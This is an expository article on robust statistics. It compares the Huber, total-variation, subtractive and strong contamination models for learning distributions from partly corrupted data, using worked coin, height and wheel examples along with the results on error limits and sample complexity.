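# Total-Variation and Huber Contamination in Robust Distribution Learning

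## Learning a distribution from partly corrupted data

Robust distribution learning, a field of statistics and theoretical computer science, studies how well an unknown probability distribution can be recovered from samples when a fraction ε of them is bad. The standard assumption is that an adversary chose the bad samples to do as much damage as possible. Researchers mostly work with two kinds of adversary. Under Huber contamination, which the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964, the adversary can only mix bad data into the good. Under total-variation (TV) contamination, the adversary can also delete good data.

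### Learning without corruption

In the clean version of the problem, a learner receives N independent samples from an unknown distribution P and must output a distribution close to P. Ben-David, Bie and colleagues point out in *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (2024) that this is impossible without prior knowledge. A thousand distinct numbers, for example, could equally have come from a smooth bell curve or from a distribution that puts all its weight on a few million scattered points. The learner therefore assumes that P belongs to a known family, such as all Gaussians (bell curves) in d dimensions. A family is learnable if, for any accuracy α and failure probability δ, some finite number of samples is enough for the output to be within α of P with probability at least 1 − δ. The same number must work for every P in the family.

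"Within α" refers to a distance, usually total variation (TV) distance, which is the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any one event. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time have a TV distance of 0.1, because their probabilities differ by 0.1 for heads and by 0.1 for tails. With two flips of each coin, the probability of two heads is 0.25 for the fair coin and 0.36 for the other, a gap of 0.11. With a hundred flips, the distance is about 0.69, which is the gap in the probability of getting at least 56 heads. TV distance ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means complete separation, so the two distributions are by then mostly separated. Similarly, when a learner estimates many coordinates, errors too small to notice in any one of them can add up to a large error overall.

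A second interpretation of the distance is more useful for corrupted data. One spin of a wheel marked from 0 to 100 can decide a flip of both coins. The fair coin shows heads when the wheel stops below 50, and the other coin shows heads when it stops below 60. Each coin keeps its own probability of heads, and the two disagree on about one spin in ten. The University of Washington lecture notes *Total variation, statistical models, and lower bounds* (2025) prove that the TV distance between any two distributions is the smallest probability with which paired draws from them can differ. A run of flips from the 60% coin therefore looks exactly like a run from the fair coin in which somebody has changed about one flip in ten.

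TV accuracy is also useful for reasons unrelated to tampering. *Product testing with single-copy measurements* (2025) emphasizes that TV limits how well someone can guess which of two equally likely distributions produced a single draw. The guess is right with probability at most (1 + TV)/2, which is 55% for one flip of our coins. If two distributions are within α in TV, the average of any function with values between 0 and 1 also differs between them by at most α. *How Does Independence Help Generalization?* (2022) gives this as its reason for choosing the distance. The learned distribution can therefore be used to estimate any probability or the average of any bounded score, and the learner need not know in advance which.

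For Gaussians with the same, known covariance, the TV distance depends only on how far apart the means are. Let Δ be the distance between the two means in units of standard deviation, so that Δ² = (μ₁−μ₂)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ₁−μ₂), where Σ is the covariance matrix. Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018), in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians*, quote the exact formula: the TV distance is the probability that a standard normal variable falls between −Δ/2 and Δ/2. This gives 0.04 for Δ = 0.1 and 0.38 for Δ = 1, and it is close to 0.4Δ for small Δ. So for small α, learning such a Gaussian to TV error α means estimating its mean to within about 2.5α standard deviations. Much of the literature on Gaussians covers only the mean for this reason, but other families don't allow the same simplification.

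### Why averages fail and medians survive

Suppose that heights in a population follow a Gaussian with mean 170 cm and standard deviation 10 cm, and a clinic records 1,000 of them. The average of the records will typically be off by about 0.3 cm. If a clerk enters ten of the heights, or 1% of the data, in millimetres (1,700 instead of 170), the average rises to 185.3 cm, which is above the height of about 93% of the population. Even a single entry of one million would raise the average to nearly 12 metres.

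The median barely changes. In the sorted list, the ten bad entries all go to the top, which moves the middle up by five places. Heights are dense near the middle of a Gaussian, so five places amount to about 0.13 cm. The shift is the same whether the bad entries read 1,700 or a million, because the median depends only on which side of it they are on. The University of Washington's *Introduction to robust statistics* (2025) gives a general bound. If outliers make up a small fraction ε of the data and N is a large enough multiple of 1/ε², then with high probability the median of Gaussian data with standard deviation σ is off by at most about √(2π)·ε·σ, or 2.5εσ. For the clinic that is 0.25 cm.

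Kamath (2025), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, splits the median's error into two terms, one of order 1/√N and one of order ε. The first is sampling noise. With 1,000 heights it is about 0.4 cm, larger than the 0.13 cm error from the one percent of heights that the clerk recorded in millimetres. With a million heights, the sampling noise shrinks to about 0.01 cm, but if one percent of the entries are still in millimetres, the 0.13 cm error remains.

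The median works partly because a Gaussian is symmetric, so its mean and median coincide. In a skewed distribution they differ, and the sample median estimates the wrong quantity even when no data are corrupted. One alternative is the truncated mean, which discards a few percent of the points at each end and averages the rest. It requires only a bound on the variance, but its error is larger, of order √ε·σ.

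### An adversary with a budget

The opening chapter of Diakonikolas and Kane's textbook, *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, assumes the worst case, in which at most a fraction ε of the data is bad but the bad points can be arbitrary. An algorithm that works against a malicious adversary under this limit also works against any other source of errors under the same limit. The chapter treats two milder assumptions as too optimistic for many uses. One is that the errors come from a random process the statistician understands, which can be added to the model as another parameter. The other is that every point is slightly off, which makes the problem one of numerical stability. Most analyses assume the learner knows ε. Kamath remarks that this usually matters little, except in some cases, such as when the covariance is also unknown.

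Sometimes the adversary represents ordinary recording errors. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled error rates from papers published between 1978 and 2008. Copying values out of medical records produced errors in 6.57% of fields. The rate was 0.29% when data was typed in once and 0.14% when two people typed it independently. These are rates per field, while ε counts whole data points. If each patient has 100 fields and errors occur independently, a rate of 0.29% per field leaves about a quarter of the patients with at least one wrong value. This means ε can be large for tables with many columns even when the typing was careful. The worst-case model also treats all the data of a patient with one wrong value as arbitrary, which is too pessimistic for a typing error.

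In data poisoning, someone plants fake points in a dataset to spoil what a machine-learning system learns from it, so the pessimistic assumption of an adversary is accurate.

The remaining case involves no bad records. Real heights do not follow a Gaussian exactly, and Ben-David and colleagues note that "Nature rarely samples exactly from Gaussians". If the true distribution lies within TV distance ε of some Gaussian, then by the wheel argument its samples look like Gaussian samples with a fraction ε altered. The "adversary" here is the mismatch between the Gaussian model and the true distribution. This case is a reason to allow deletions as well as additions, because a real distribution can have less mass than the Gaussian in some regions as easily as more.

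### The error that more data cannot remove

In the two-coin example, an adversary with a budget of ε = 5% can change one flip in twenty. If the coin is fair, the adversary can turn tails into heads until the learner sees 55% heads. If the true rate is 60%, turning heads into tails also gives 55%. A million flips would establish the 55% rate very precisely, but the learner still couldn't tell which coin produced it. The learner's safest estimate is 55%, which is off by 0.05 in either case.

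The textbook's general version of this argument takes any two distributions P and Q within TV distance 2ε of each other. Their even mixture is within ε of both, so an adversary who can add and delete data can make it look like samples from that mixture, whether the true distribution is P or Q. No algorithm can then tell P from Q, however many samples it has, so none can guarantee a TV error much below ε. (Adversaries who can only add, or only delete, can still confuse pairs that are roughly ε apart.) At ε = 1/2 the argument covers every pair of distributions, because TV distance is never more than 1. Results in this area therefore assume that most of the data is good.

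In the clinic example, two Gaussians at TV distance 2% have means about 0.5 cm apart. An adversary who can both add and delete data with a 1% budget can therefore force an error of 0.25 cm on any method, which matches the bound for the median. So in one dimension, the median is about as good as any method can be.

The size of the unavoidable error in the mean depends on the family of distributions. Suppose the learner knows only that the standard deviation is at most 1. One distribution in this family always gives 0, and another gives 10 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. The second has mean 0.1 and a standard deviation just under 1. With ε = 1%, a learner who sees that about 1% of the samples are 10 cannot tell whether they are outliers or part of the true distribution, and the two possible means differ by 0.1, ten times ε. In general, the unavoidable error for this family is of order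 √ε. Without a bound on the standard deviation, the 10 could be a billion or any larger number, so no estimator can guarantee a bounded error in the mean.

In learning theory, the problem is *realizable* when P belongs to the family. Otherwise, opt denotes the TV distance from the true distribution to the nearest member of the family. A learner is *agnostic* if its error is at most a constant times opt, plus a term that vanishes with more samples. It is *semi-agnostic* if its error is at most f(opt) plus such a term, where f(opt) goes to zero as opt does and does not depend on the number of coordinates. *Agnostic Product Mixed State Tomography via Robust Statistics* (Arulandu, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2025) uses these definitions, but Ben-David and colleagues note that some authors reserve "agnostic" for a constant of exactly 1 and call everything looser semi-agnostic.

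If opt = 0.02, and ignoring constants, an agnostic learner has error 0.02, a learner with f(opt) = opt·log(1/opt) has error 0.08, and one with f(opt) = √opt has error 0.14. For strings of d independent bits, learning each bit separately easily gives error d·opt, but this satisfies neither definition. With 100 bits the bound is 2, which is useless because the distance never exceeds 1. Some families of distributions are learnable in the realizable case but not in the agnostic case, and *Actually, All Learnable Distribution Classes Are Privately Learnable* (2026) starts from this fact in the agnostic case.

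### What fast algorithms can reach

The results so far describe the information-theoretic limit, the best accuracy any method can reach with unlimited computation. The distinction between this limit and what an efficient algorithm can achieve matters little in one dimension, where sorting the data is enough to find the median, but it matters a great deal in high dimensions.

Taking the median of each coordinate separately can give a large error in high dimensions. Suppose 1% of the data points are outliers with a huge value in every coordinate. They push each median up by about 0.0125 standard deviations, as in the clinic. The overall error in the mean is √d times as large, which is 1.25 standard deviations with 10,000 coordinates. By the Gaussian formula, that is a TV error of about 0.47.

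Another extension, the Tukey median, which John Tukey proposed in 1975, avoids this. Every flat cut through a candidate point leaves some share of the data on each side, and the Tukey median is the point for which the smallest such share is largest. For Gaussian data its error is of order √(d/N) + ε, so the error due to corruption does not grow with d and matches the information-theoretic limit up to a constant. However, computing the Tukey median is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can do it in a reasonable time on every input. A related method checks a finite set of directions, but the size of the set has to grow exponentially with d. With 50 coordinates, it would be something like 2⁵⁰ directions, about a thousand trillion. In a 1997 retrospective that Kamath quotes, Huber complained that none of the recently proposed robust techniques seemed usable on a regression problem with a table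 of 2,000 rows by 50 columns.

For decades, the available methods had either an error that grew with the dimension or a running time that grew impractically fast with it. The first algorithms to avoid both problems came in 2016. They run in polynomial time, meaning time that grows only as a fixed power of the input size, and the best of them has a corruption error of order ε·√log(1/ε) instead of ε. At ε = 1% the extra factor is about 2. This factor could be a flaw of these algorithms or unavoidable for any fast method. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (2016) posed the more general question of whether robustness creates a gap between what is possible and what is possible quickly. Such gaps appear in many other statistical problems, and Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) survey several in *High-Dimensional Statistics*.

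Nobody can currently prove outright that a statistical problem of this kind has no fast algorithm, so researchers prove it for a large class of algorithms called Statistical Query (SQ) algorithms. An SQ algorithm submits functions with values between −1 and 1 instead of handling individual samples, and for each function it receives the average under the distribution, accurate to within a set tolerance τ.

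An SQ algorithm can find the median height by asking what fraction of heights lies below 170 cm, then below 175 or 165 depending on the answer, and continuing until it closes in on the value where the fraction is one half. Most standard methods can also be written as SQ algorithms, and *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Clique* (2012) credits the computer scientist Michael Kearns with showing this for many learning algorithms. Averaging over roughly 1/τ² samples is enough to answer a query with tolerance τ, so a tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to about 10,000 samples. The number of queries is a proxy for running time. An SQ lower bound proves that every SQ algorithm for a task needs either an enormous number of queries or an extremely small tolerance.

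Statistical query (SQ) lower bounds are weaker than the two-coin argument, which applies to every method. In the SQ model, the errors in the answers may be chosen maliciously within the tolerance, and Maleki and colleagues point out that this can make the model too pessimistic. They give the example of recovering a hidden pattern from noisy four-dimensional arrays with p entries along each side. SQ algorithms that make a polynomial number of queries need at least about p³ samples, and in some versions p⁴, but a fast method based on eigenvalues or singular values succeeds with about p². An SQ lower bound for a robust problem is good evidence that fast algorithms will not do better, but an algorithm outside the SQ class still could.

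## 1964–1965: Huber defines two kinds of contamination

Both adversaries of robust distribution learning go back to papers that Peter Huber published in 1964 and 1965. At the time, statisticians had a well-developed theory for data that follow a model exactly but very little for data that follow it only approximately. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, traces this gap to Ronald Fisher's 1922 theory of exact parametric models, which are families of distributions specified by a few numbers. Egon Pearson showed in 1931 that the gap mattered for statistical tests, and John Tukey showed in 1960 that it mattered for estimation. Hampel credits Huber with the first general mathematical definition of a model that holds only approximately.

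In *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, Huber argued that Gauss had assumed normally distributed errors mainly for computational convenience. The central limit theorem, the usual justification for this assumption, explains at most why many real distributions are close to normal. But even when a distribution is close to normal, seemingly mild deviations can make the variance of the sample mean very large.

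### Adding bad data

Huber's 1964 model is a mixture:

P′ = (1 − ε)P + εB

Here P is the true distribution, B is any distribution the adversary picks, and the learner receives independent samples from P′. Each sample comes from P with probability 1 − ε and from B otherwise. In the 1964 paper, P was a Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown centre, ε was known, and B represented gross errors, like the clinic's heights in millimetres.

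Equivalently, P′ is an ε-Huber corruption of P exactly when P′(x) ≥ (1 − ε)P(x) for every outcome x. Any mixture (1 − ε)P + εB satisfies this inequality because εB is never negative. Conversely, if the inequality holds, then P′ − (1 − ε)P is never negative and has total mass ε, so dividing it by ε gives a distribution B. For continuous distributions, the inequality must hold for every event, such as a height above 190 cm, instead of for single outcomes.

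Because the inequality is multiplicative, it bounds the probabilities of rare outcomes by the same factor as those of common ones. If ε is 2% and some outcome has probability one in a million under P′, its true probability is at most about 1.02 in a million. An outcome that has probability zero under P′ also has probability zero under P.

Researchers usually describe Huber's adversary as only adding data. In a sample of fixed size, each bad record replaces a good one, but the adversary cannot choose which good records are replaced. A clerk who garbles each patient's height with probability 1%, regardless of the height, produces 1% Huber contamination whatever the garbled entries look like. A clerk who garbles the same number of records, but only those of very tall patients, does not produce 1% Huber contamination, because tall patients' records are then lost at a much higher rate than everyone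 else's.

Huber's main theorem requires B to be symmetric, although the model allows any B. With an arbitrary B, several different centres of the Gaussian can be compatible with the same P′. Huber thought this ambiguity small for small ε and rather irrelevant in practice, but awkward for a theory of optimal estimators. Symmetry makes the centre well defined, so the only issue is how noisy the estimate becomes. The best estimator in that setting chooses the value T that minimizes a total penalty on the differences between T and the data points. The penalty grows quadratically for small differences and linearly for large ones, which puts the estimator between the mean (quadratic throughout) and the median (linear throughout). Later work on learning distributions mostly dropped the symmetry requirement and made the ambiguity its main subject, since it is the source of the error that more data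 cannot remove.

### Deleting as well as adding

Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, turned to the problem of deciding which of two known distributions produced the data. The standard test takes the ratio of each observation's probabilities under the two distributions and multiplies these ratios together. A single ratio of zero or infinity can therefore determine the result regardless of the other observations. Huber proved, for two types of neighbourhood, that a test which limits each ratio to a fixed range is optimal when the true distribution lies in a neighbourhood of one of the two candidates.

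*Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) defines both of Huber's contamination models. The first is the set of mixtures from 1964. The second is the set of all distributions P′ within total variation distance ε of P, which researchers now call TV contamination. *Robustly Learning Mixtures of k Arbitrary Gaussians* (Bakshi, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2021) describes TV contamination as a sequence of steps. The learner first announces how many samples it wants. The adversary, who knows P, then picks any P′ within distance ε, and the learner gets that many independent samples from P′.

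The TV model also has an equivalent form, which makes the deletions visible. P′ is within TV distance ε of P exactly when there are distributions R, A and B such that

P = (1 − ε)R + εA and P′ = (1 − ε)R + εB.

The adversary removes the part A, keeps the part R, and puts B where A was. The two lines differ only in the last term, so no event changes in probability by more than ε, and the distance is at most ε. Conversely, any P′ within distance ε of P can be written this way. If the distance is exactly ε, the overlap, which is the smaller of P(x) and P′(x) at each outcome x, has total mass 1 − ε, and rescaling it gives R. The mass of P above the overlap adds up to ε, as does the mass of P′ above it, and rescaling these two leftovers gives A and B. If the distance is smaller than ε, the overlap has mass greater than 1 − ε, and the excess is moved into both leftovers before rescaling.

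Suppose the adversary at the clinic has a budget of 1%. The tallest 1% of patients are taller than about 193.3 cm. Under TV contamination, the adversary can replace all of their heights with, for example, 165 cm, leaving only ordinary heights in the data. Under Huber contamination, the tall patients must keep at least 99% of their original share.

*Discriminability of Robust Test Under Heavy Contamination* covers both of Huber's neighbourhoods with one condition, that P′(E) ≥ (1 − ε)P(E) − δ for every event E. Setting δ to zero gives Huber's mixtures, and setting ε to zero gives the TV ball of radius δ. In the TV ball, an event's probability can fall by up to δ, so an event with probability below δ under P can have probability zero under P′.

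The 1964 paper had already considered a looser neighbourhood, in which the probability of a value at or below t may shift by at most ε for every threshold t. TV contamination is stricter because it puts the same limit on every event. If the clinic rounds heights to the nearest millimetre, for example, the probability below any threshold changes by at most about 0.2%, but the TV distance between the rounded and unrounded distributions is 1, since the rounded heights all fall on a grid of points that a Gaussian hits with probability zero. TV contamination is therefore a model of a few arbitrary errors, but a poor model of many tiny ones. For rounding, some researchers instead use the Wasserstein distance, which also takes into account how far the probability has to move (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*).

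### Deleting only

In the subtractive model, the adversary discards a share of P, at most ε, and rescales the rest to get P′. This is equivalent to requiring P′(x) ≤ P(x)/(1 − ε) for every x, because the remaining part never exceeds P and rescaling multiplies it by at most 1/(1 − ε). Ben-David and colleagues use an equivalent definition, in which mixing some distribution A into P′ with weight ε recovers P. P′ is therefore a subtractive corruption of P exactly when P is a Huber corruption of P′.

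Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, interpret subtraction as selective censoring. Each record survives with a probability that depends on its value, and the learner sees only the survivors. This can happen without malice, for example if tall patients skip their appointments more often. The number of surviving records is random, but they show that for testing this changes the number of samples needed by at most a constant factor. They define ε differently, by P′(x) ≤ (1 + ε)P(x), so ε = 0.1 corresponds to deleting at most 1/11 of the data, or about 9.1%.

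Deleting records does limited damage to the mean when the data are Gaussian. Removing the tallest 1% of patients lowers the mean height by about 0.27 cm, whereas a single added entry of one million raised the mean of 1,000 records by nearly ten metres. But the records left after deletion are all genuine, so a method that looks for bad points to remove won't find any.

TV contamination deletes a share ε of P to get R, then adds a share ε of new data to get P′.

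### What carries over between the models

Every ε-Huber corruption is also an ε-TV corruption. In the decomposition into R, A and B, setting R and A both equal to P turns the first line into P = (1 − ε)P + εP, which is always true, and the second into Huber's mixture. Huber's adversary is thus a TV adversary with the extra constraint that R, the part kept, must be P itself. The TV distance between P and the mixture is ε times the TV distance between P and B, so it reaches ε only if B puts all its mass where P has none.

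The converse fails. Suppose an outcome x has positive probability less than ε under P. A TV adversary with budget ε can move all of that probability to other outcomes, producing a distribution P′ with P′(x) = 0. Huber contamination with budget δ requires P′(x) ≥ (1 − δ)P(x), which is positive for every δ below 1, so a Huber adversary cannot produce P′ unless it can replace the whole distribution.

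Two rules follow for reading results in this area, provided that ε is the same in both models:

- If a method has a guarantee against TV contamination, the same guarantee holds against Huber contamination, because the method has already coped with every corruption that Huber's adversary could choose.
- If no method can succeed under Huber contamination, none can succeed under TV contamination, because the TV adversary can simply choose the corruption that defeated everyone.

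Neither rule works in reverse. A method that handles added data may fail when good data are also deleted, and an impossibility proof that relies on deletions does not rule out a solution when the adversary can only add data. The same rules connect the subtractive model to the TV model, since deleting at most an ε fraction of P's mass moves P by at most ε in TV distance. They don't connect the subtractive model to Huber's, because neither contains the other.

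Some theorems guarantee an output close to the true P, and others an output close to the contaminated P′. Ben-David and colleagues point out that this difference matters little for additive contamination. P and P′ are within ε of each other, so by the triangle inequality an output within αε of one is within (α + 1)ε of the other, where α is the constant in the guarantee. The same argument works for TV contamination. Learning under TV contamination is the same problem as agnostic learning with opt at most ε.

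### Two coins

For a coin, each model reduces to the range of heads probabilities the adversary can produce. The table gives these ranges for a fair coin with ε = 10% and for a coin that lands heads 1% of the time with ε = 2%.

| Contamination | Fair coin, ε = 0.1 | Coin with 1% heads, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Huber | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.0098 to 0.0298 |
| Subtractive | 0.444 to 0.556 | 0 to 0.0102 |
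| TV | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.03 |

With the fair coin, the TV adversary can shift the rate of heads twice as far as Huber's adversary can. The TV adversary can raise the rate by 10 percentage points by changing 10% of all flips from tails to heads. Huber's adversary replaces a random 10% of the flips with heads, but half of those were already heads, so the rate rises by only 5 points.

The two models differ more on the rare coin. In a million clean flips, about 10,000 are heads. The TV adversary can delete all of them with half its budget, so a learner who sees no heads can conclude only that the true rate is at most 2%. Huber's adversary has to leave about 9,800 of them, so under Huber contamination a very long run with no heads would mean that the coin essentially never lands heads.

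Huber's adversary can still make most occurrences of the rare outcome fake. At the top of the range, 2.98% of the flips are heads, and about two thirds of those are fake. If heads marked patients with a rare disease, and the learner wanted to know which symptoms go with it, most of the relevant records would be fake. The real records would still be in the data, though, whereas TV contamination could remove all of them.

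For this coin alone, the erasure does little harm, since an estimate of 0 is off by just 0.01. The harm can be much greater when the learner needs the rare outcome to learn something else, as with the symptoms, or when a distribution has many such coins and the errors add up.

### When two distributions become indistinguishable

Suppose the learner must decide between two candidates P and Q. If the adversary can turn both into the same P′, no number of samples will help. The largest TV distance between P and Q at which this can happen is different in each model.

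Under Huber contamination, a shared P′ must satisfy P′(x) ≥ (1 − ε)P(x) and P′(x) ≥ (1 − ε)Q(x), so at each outcome it must be at least 1 − ε times the larger of P(x) and Q(x). These larger probabilities add up to 1 + t. Since P′ has total mass 1 and the adversary can put any leftover mass anywhere, a shared P′ exists exactly when (1 − ε)(1 + t) ≤ 1, or equivalently t ≤ ε/(1 − ε). *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) uses the same threshold to prove a lower bound on the error of any estimator.

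Under TV contamination, the threshold is 2ε. When P and Q are at most 2ε apart, the adversary can use their even mixture, as in the textbook's argument. At larger distances, no P′ is within ε of both, by the triangle inequality.

In the subtractive model, P′ can be at most 1/(1 − ε) times the smaller of the two probabilities at each point. These smaller probabilities add up to 1 − t, so the condition is (1 − t)/(1 − ε) ≥ 1, or t ≤ ε. Vallinayagam and colleagues state the threshold as ε/(1 + ε), which is the same result in their convention.

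With ε = 10%, contamination can make two distributions indistinguishable if their TV distance is at most 0.1 for subtraction, about 0.111 for Huber and 0.2 for TV. Under TV contamination, a fair coin and a coin with 70% heads can both show 60% heads. Under Huber contamination, a fair coin can be mistaken for one with at most about 61.1% heads, in which case both show 55% heads.

The TV threshold is 2(1 − ε) times the Huber threshold. This factor is nearly 2 when ε is small and falls to 1 at ε = 1/2, where both thresholds equal 1.

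Beyond the threshold, a simple test can distinguish P from Q. It measures how often the event on which P and Q differ most occurs in the sample, then picks the distribution whose probability for that event is closer to the observed frequency. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) proves that under TV contamination this test errs with probability at most 2·exp(−N(t − 2ε)²/2). With ε = 10%, about 4,240 flips are enough to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 75% of the time, with an error probability of at most 1%. If the other coin lands heads 71% of the time, just past the threshold, the bound gives about 106,000 flips.

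The same event also distinguishes P from Q under Huber contamination, but with a different cutoff. If the event E is more likely under P, its probability after contamination is at least (1 − ε)P(E) when P is the true distribution and at most (1 − ε)Q(E) + ε when Q is. The first bound exceeds the second by (1 − ε)t − ε, which is positive exactly when t exceeds ε/(1 − ε).

Similar thresholds appear in learning a rule that labels inputs as yes or no. The model closest to Huber's is malicious noise, where an adversary supplies each labelled example with probability ε. The counterpart of TV contamination is nasty noise, where the adversary sees all the examples and then alters any fraction ε of them. For a learner that outputs a fixed rule, the best possible error is about ε/(1 − ε) under malicious noise and 2ε under nasty noise. The proof for nasty noise uses two rules that disagree on one frequent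 input, so the learner must choose one label for it. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves that a learner can do better if it may output probabilities instead of labels. Its best error is half of ε/(1 − ε) under malicious noise. Under nasty noise it is 1.5ε in general, and ε if the learner knows how the inputs are distributed.

### Strong contamination and the names

The Huber, TV and subtractive adversaries are all oblivious, meaning they choose P′ before anyone draws a sample. In the strong contamination model, the adversary sees N clean samples from P and then replaces up to εN of them with any points. Blanchet and colleagues express this limit as a TV distance of at most ε between the clean and altered samples, treating each sample as a distribution that gives its N points equal weight.

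With 1,000 heights and ε = 1%, a strong adversary can alter at most ten records. Under TV contamination the number of altered records is random, typically between about seven and thirteen. For large N this randomness is negligible, so a strong adversary with a slightly larger ε can imitate a TV adversary by altering each clean point according to a rule the TV adversary could have fixed in advance. A guarantee against strong contamination therefore also covers TV contamination, up to a small loss in ε. Research on how much more an adversary gains from seeing the sample dates mainly from the 2020s.

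Authors use several names for the same model:

| Name | Also called | What the adversary does |
|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination | additive contamination, ε-contamination | mixes in bad data, before sampling |
| Subtractive contamination | selective censoring | deletes good data, before sampling |
| TV contamination | general contamination, full-neighbourhood contamination | deletes and adds, before sampling |
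| Strong contamination | adaptive contamination, nasty noise | sees the sample, then replaces points |

The well-known paper *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) uses the name "strong contamination model" in a different sense from this table. Its adversary sees (1 − ε)N clean samples and then adds εN arbitrary points, but cannot remove clean ones. This is Huber contamination, except that the adversary sees the clean samples first. Readers who go by the name alone would wrongly assume that the paper's guarantees extend to an adversary who replaces points. Bakshi and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2017 paper, use the name in the usual sense.

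The 2017 algorithm discards suspicious points, so the restriction to additions also limits how many good points it can discard. If it discarded a fraction ε of them, the remaining data would look as though an adversary had deleted good points, and the proof would no longer apply. The analysis therefore has to show that the algorithm discards only a fraction of order ε/log(1/ε) of the good points.

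## From 1965: The best possible accuracy under each model

When ε is small, Huber's adversary can make two distributions indistinguishable if their TV distance is at most about ε, and the TV adversary can do so if it is at most 2ε. This suggests that the ability to delete data gives the adversary an advantage of about a factor of 2. For a learner with unlimited computing time, this estimate is roughly right in two well-studied problems: deciding which of two known distributions produced the data, and estimating the mean of a Gaussian.

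### The likelihood ratio test

Suppose wheel P lands on red 40% of the time, on black 58% and on green 2%. Wheel Q lands on red and on black half the time each, and never on green. Someone spins one of the wheels many times, and the learner has to work out which one.

The likelihood ratio test assigns a red the ratio 0.8 (40% under P divided by 50% under Q), a black 1.16 and a green infinity. It chooses P if the product of the ratios over all spins is above 1. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that no test does better on clean data. In this example, the result depends mostly on whether a green appears, which happens at least once in 150 spins under P with probability 95%.

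Now suppose the wheel is Q, and Huber's adversary replaces a random 1% of the spins with greens. A run of 150 spins then contains a green about 78% of the time, and the test wrongly chooses P. More data makes this mistake more likely. The test has the same problem with ordinary distributions. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) point out in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* that the test depends on the sample mean when the distributions are two Gaussians with the same variance. One huge outlier can therefore decide the outcome.

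Huber solved this by clipping each ratio, raising it to c′ if it is below c′ and lowering it to c″ if it is above c″, where c′ < 1 < c″. For the two Gaussians, the logarithm of the ratio is a linear function of the observation, and clipping makes it constant at both ends. Distant points therefore have limited influence on the test, as they do on Huber's 1964 estimator.

### Least favourable distributions

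The right clipping limits follow from the adversary's best strategy. In both of Huber's models, there is a corruption P* of P and a corruption Q* of Q that are the hardest to tell apart, called the least favourable distributions. For any likelihood ratio test between P* and Q*, no corruption of P within the budget causes more errors than P*, and no corruption of Q within the budget causes more than Q*. Huber proved that this holds for any number of samples. The learner can therefore run the ordinary likelihood ratio test between P* and Q*, as if the data came from exactly one of them. This is the clipped test, because P*/Q* equals P/Q wherever P/Q lies between the limits, and equals the nearer limit elsewhere.

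Let H be the set of outcomes where P/Q is above c″, and L the set where it is below c′. Under Huber contamination, the adversary who corrupts Q adds mass on H until the ratio there has fallen to c″. The adversary who corrupts P adds mass on L until the ratio there has risen to c′. The limits are the values at which this uses up the whole budget:

P(H)/c″ − Q(H) = ε/(1 − ε) and c′·Q(L) − P(L) = ε/(1 − ε)

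Under TV contamination, the adversary can push the ratio from both sides. On H, for instance, a corruption of Q adds mass and a corruption of P removes it. The equations become:

(P(H) − c″·Q(H))/(1 + c″) = ε and (c′·Q(L) − P(L))/(1 + c′) = ε

For the two wheels with ε = 1%, H contains only green under Huber contamination, so 0.02/c″ = 0.0101 and c″ = 1.98. The corrupted Q is 1% green, all of it added by the adversary, while the corrupted P keeps 99% of its original 2%. Under TV contamination, the adversary can also turn about half of P's greens into reds, leaving both wheels about 1% green. The exact solution also changes a few blacks and gives black and green the same likelihood ratio.

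| Ratio used by the test | Red | Black | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contamination | 0.8 | 1.16 | infinite |
| Huber, ε = 1% | 0.820 | 1.16 | 1.98 |
| TV, ε = 1% | 0.837 | 1.157 | 1.157 |

A green is still the best evidence for P under Huber contamination, though far from conclusive, but under TV contamination it is no better evidence for P than a black.

Saha and Ramdas extended the theory to problems where each hypothesis is a set of distributions. Their tests also stay valid if the analyst decides when to stop while watching the data arrive.

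### How many samples each adversary costs

Define the sample size as the smallest N for which the probabilities of the two possible mistakes, each under its worst corruption, add up to at most 1/10. Up to a constant factor, it equals 1/h², where h² is the squared Hellinger distance between the least favourable distributions:

h² = Σ (√P*(x) − √Q*(x))²

This distance gives great weight to outcomes that only one of the two distributions produces. Greens contribute 0.02 if their share is 2% in one distribution and zero in the other, while blacks contribute only 0.0002 if their shares are 52% and 50%.

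Vallinayagam and colleagues compare the models using wheels like these, but with much smaller differences. P now lands on red 49.9% of the time, on black 50.08% and on green 0.02%, while Q is unchanged. The table gives 1/h² for two budgets, so the number of spins needed is a constant multiple of each entry.

| Contamination | Budget 0.01% | Budget 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Subtractive | 10,000 | 1.5 million |
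| Huber | 56,000 | 1.6 million |
| TV | 1.6 million | 2.8 million |

At a budget of 0.01%, the TV adversary can make greens almost uninformative by halving P's greens and adding the same number to Q. The learner must then rely on tiny differences in red and black. Huber's adversary can add the greens to Q but cannot remove any from P, so P still has twice as many. With twice the budget, it can add enough to match P. At equal budgets, the gap in sample size also widens as the wheels become more alike, because the sample size grows like 1/ε under Huber contamination and 1/ε² under TV contamination.

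Vallinayagam and colleagues proved in 2026 that doubling the budget always closes the gap in this way. Write n(ε) for the sample size with budget ε, and a ≲ b if a is at most a constant times b. For all distributions P and Q on a finite set, provided that ε is at most a quarter of the TV distance between them,

n_Hub(ε) ≲ n_TV(ε) ≲ n_Hub(2ε).

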